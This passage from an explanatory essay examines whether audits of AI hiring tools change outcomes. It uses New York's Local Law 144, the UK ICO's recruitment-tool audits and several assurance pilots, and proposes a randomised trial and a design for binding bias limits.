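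Because of missing data, the true ratios could be higher or lower than the published ones. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, and another 25 applicants didn't state their sex. The true ratio would be 0.64 if all 25 were women the tool rejected, and 1.04 if all 25 were women it selected. When Gerchick and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely all to belong to one group. Under the milder assumption that these applicants resemble the others, the figure falls to 28%.

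An employer may also post an audit that contains little or none of its own data, because the law lets employers pool their records. If there isn't enough historical data, the auditor may use test data instead. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, which would make any tool look fair.

### Two years of enforcement

The city relied on complaints, but an applicant who doesn't know that a tool ranked her can't complain about it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached DCWP. The agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's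 staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

The agency hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration could help officials judge whether a tool is in scope, because they can watch a recruiter work and see how much the ranking counts.

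DCWP also has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells the law firm's clients to expect more aggressive enforcement by the agency in general. More inspectors should find more missing audits, but they still couldn't order an employer to stop using a tool because its published ratio was 0.4.

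### Did any employer decide differently?

At least one employer changed how it hired, though it did so to stay outside the law and not because an audit had found a fault. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' follow-up questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them, and one said it had chosen not to use its automated tools for jobs based in New York. This doesn't show that applicants were better off, because nobody had to publish impact ratios for the recruiters' own decisions.

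Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, mostly auditors, between July and December 2023. Some said that clients had begun to discuss how they used AI, had written down for the first time what a system did, and had given more of their staff a say. Others had trouble getting data. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. Several providers were reluctant to hand over data, and because the law didn't oblige them to cooperate, the employer had to persuade them.

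These interviews can show how an audit might change a company, but they can't establish how often it does. Several interviewees also sold advice on responsible AI, which two of them described as more lucrative than audits, so they had some incentive to believe that audits lead to wider reform.

### Recommendations, case studies and pilots

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited firms that develop or provide software for finding, screening and selecting job applicants (*AI tools in recruitment*, 2024). All the firms had agreed to take part. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the auditors made 296 recommendations and issued 42 advisory notes (Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools*). They found too little testing of accuracy and unnecessary collection of personal data. Some tools inferred applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names, and some let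 recruiters filter people by protected characteristics (BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment*, 2024).

The ICO (2024) reported that the companies accepted or partially accepted every recommendation. This is a better response than anything on record in New York, and the recommendations were specific enough to act on. For example, a company that agrees to stop guessing ethnicity from names has to change its product. But accepting a recommendation is only a promise to act on it, "partially" could cover a wide range of responses, and the number of accepted recommendations doesn't measure how many applicants were treated better. Firms with more to hide could also have refused to take part. Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* notes that the audits left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data, so they don't cover a CV-ranking tool built on a large language model.

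Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi followed the drug maker AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit, which examines whether an organisation's conduct is consistent with ethical principles. In their 2022 case study, the main difficulties were ordinary problems of running a large organisation: getting decentralised departments to follow the same standards, deciding what the audit would cover, and winning staff support. AstraZeneca also struggled to measure actual outcomes, which would have been the most useful evidence. The study covers a single company that had chosen to be audited, with no similar company for comparison.

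Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot (2025) paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers had to work out with each organisation which risks mattered in its setting, and suitable test data seldom existed beforehand. The pilot was meant to teach participants how to test such applications, and it had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether testing made the applications less harmful.

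Kim and colleagues' two trials of their assurance method, published in January 2026, show how much timing matters. In one, the researchers interviewed four employees about a tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already dropped. The company's leaders had wanted to be seen doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was feasible, and the team hadn't properly consulted the people who would use the tool. An assessor could have pointed out these problems before anyone wrote any code, but the trial came too late to change any decision about the project.

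The second system, for allocating housing assistance, was still in testing. Seven people involved in it gave interviews, but nobody in need of housing did. The assessors didn't examine the system's data or measured performance in either trial, although the method is supposed to cover outcomes as well as process. Six outside experts mostly thought the method was sound and usable. One couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, which suggests that a voluntary method may mainly reach companies that need it least.

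### How little anyone has measured

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for better measurement of how governments oversee AI, writing that "good governance cannot simply be assumed from the existence of governance mechanisms." According to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026), the Institute found limited evidence that current approaches to assurance work. It also found that reporting was inconsistent and that harms to society were difficult to measure. Governments, including the UK's, were introducing frameworks quickly without settling how they would judge success.

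This is not evidence that assurance fails. The Gujarat trial showed that truthful audits can reduce pollution when a regulator is ready to act on them. There is no comparable result for AI, positive or negative, although governments and companies already spend a lot of money on the assumption that assurance works.

### What makes a finding usable

The cases do suggest what a decision-maker needs. The last column below applies this to an employer that is choosing the hiring tool.

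| What the decision needs | Local Law 144 | The ICO's audits | The hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated limit | None | Legal duties, with no numerical limit for bias | A gap of at most five points |
| A named decision-maker | None; the employer only has to post the result | The audited company, which answers each recommendation | The employer's head of recruitment |
| Power to refuse or withdraw | The city can fine an employer for a missing audit, but not for a bad result | The ICO can enforce data protection law, though it audited these firms by consent | A contract that lets the employer suspend the tool without penalty |
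| Publication | On each employer's own website | A summary report | A public register that includes failed audits |

These features work much better together. New York requires employers to publish a ratio but sets no limit on it, so an employer can comply by posting a terrible one, and a careful lawyer may advise it not to comply. If the head of recruitment has a limit but can't suspend her three-year contract, she will learn that the tool is unfair and keep paying for it.

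Organisations also set up expert groups without giving them any decisions to make. The UK government's Responsible AI Advisory Panel recommends good practice to public bodies, but the Government Digital Service (GDS, 2026) clearly states that the panel is not a governance body and can't provide assurance that those bodies act responsibly. Someone else must therefore be able to stop a bad system, and the public should know who that is.

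Publication is the hardest of the four to get right, because it can discourage the audits it is meant to make public. Wright and colleagues point out that employers have no safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those that publish in good faith. A city could waive its own fines for an employer that publishes a bad result and fixes or withdraws the tool within, say, 90 days. It shouldn't take away rejected applicants' right to sue, since they would then bear the burden of encouraging employers to publish. A central register would also help, especially if auditors had to file every completed audit themselves.

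### A trial that follows the applicants

Kim and colleagues think a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years. Researchers could, for example, recruit 600 employers that are about to start using a hiring tool and randomly assign them to three groups of 200. Employers in the first group would carry on as usual. Those in the second would receive an independent assurance report and could do what they liked with it. Those in the third would receive the same kind of report, but a named manager would have to suspend any tool that exceeded the five-point limit until the provider had fixed it.

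If a fifth of the tools exceeded the limit, about 40 employers in each group would have something to change. Suppose 20 acted in the group that only received a report, and all 40 acted in the group that was required to. The difference between these two groups would be ten percentage points, nearly three times its standard error, so the trial could probably detect it. The researchers would store the first group's applications and test its tools at the end of the year, because it would be wrong to know that a tool was discriminating and say nothing.

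The trial should measure how many suitable women and men miss an interview at every employer, including those that gave up their tool. It can do this by offering a random sample of rejected applicants the same blind work test. Counting suspended tools wouldn't be enough, because if employers drop a tool with a six-point gap and go back to recruiters with a ten-point gap, assurance will have changed the decision and made things worse. If the second group does no better than the first, publishing reports is largely a waste of money. If only the third group does better, the benefit comes from the duty to act.

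A cheaper option is to take companies that hire both in New York and elsewhere, and compare how the make-up of their new staff changed in each place after July 2023. Groves and colleagues note that federal rules already require employers to keep anonymised demographic records of their hiring. The comparison could start now, but it would be less convincing than a trial because other things also changed in those years.

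### When a pass mark replaces judgement

The third group's binding limit would worry many critics of audits, because people tend to stop questioning a tool once it has passed. Some of New York's auditors and vendors already encourage this, even though the law sets no pass mark. Gerchick and colleagues found a red, yellow and green dashboard on which every result was green, although the audit used only test data. Another auditor said tools had "passed" although demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

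A pass mark can also favour the tool with weaker evidence. Suppose one provider reports a gap of 4.8 points from a test on 100 qualified women and 100 qualified men, and a rival reports 5.2 points from 2,500 of each. An employer that checks only whether a tool passed will buy the first. But with shortlist rates of around 30%, the first tool's true gap could plausibly be as large as 17 points, while the second's is probably between about 3 and 8.

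Supporters of a limit can reply that New York set none, which left employers entirely free to use their own judgement, and there is little sign that many used it to protect applicants. Wright and colleagues would accept a minimum ratio even if it were arbitrary and blunt. A small employer can't be expected to interpret 23 ratios, and a public limit at least lets applicants see when an employer has ignored it. Setting the limit still requires judgement, but legislators or regulators exercise it openly.

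That reply seems right, provided failing and passing have different consequences. A failed test should stop the employer from using the tool, whatever the manager thinks of it, while a pass should only allow her to consider it. The regulator could also apply the limit to the upper end of the plausible range instead of the measured gap. Both tools in the example would then fail, and the first provider would have to run a proper test before it could sell anything. Once a tool passed, the manager would still have to explain in writing why the test applies to the jobs she wants to fill.
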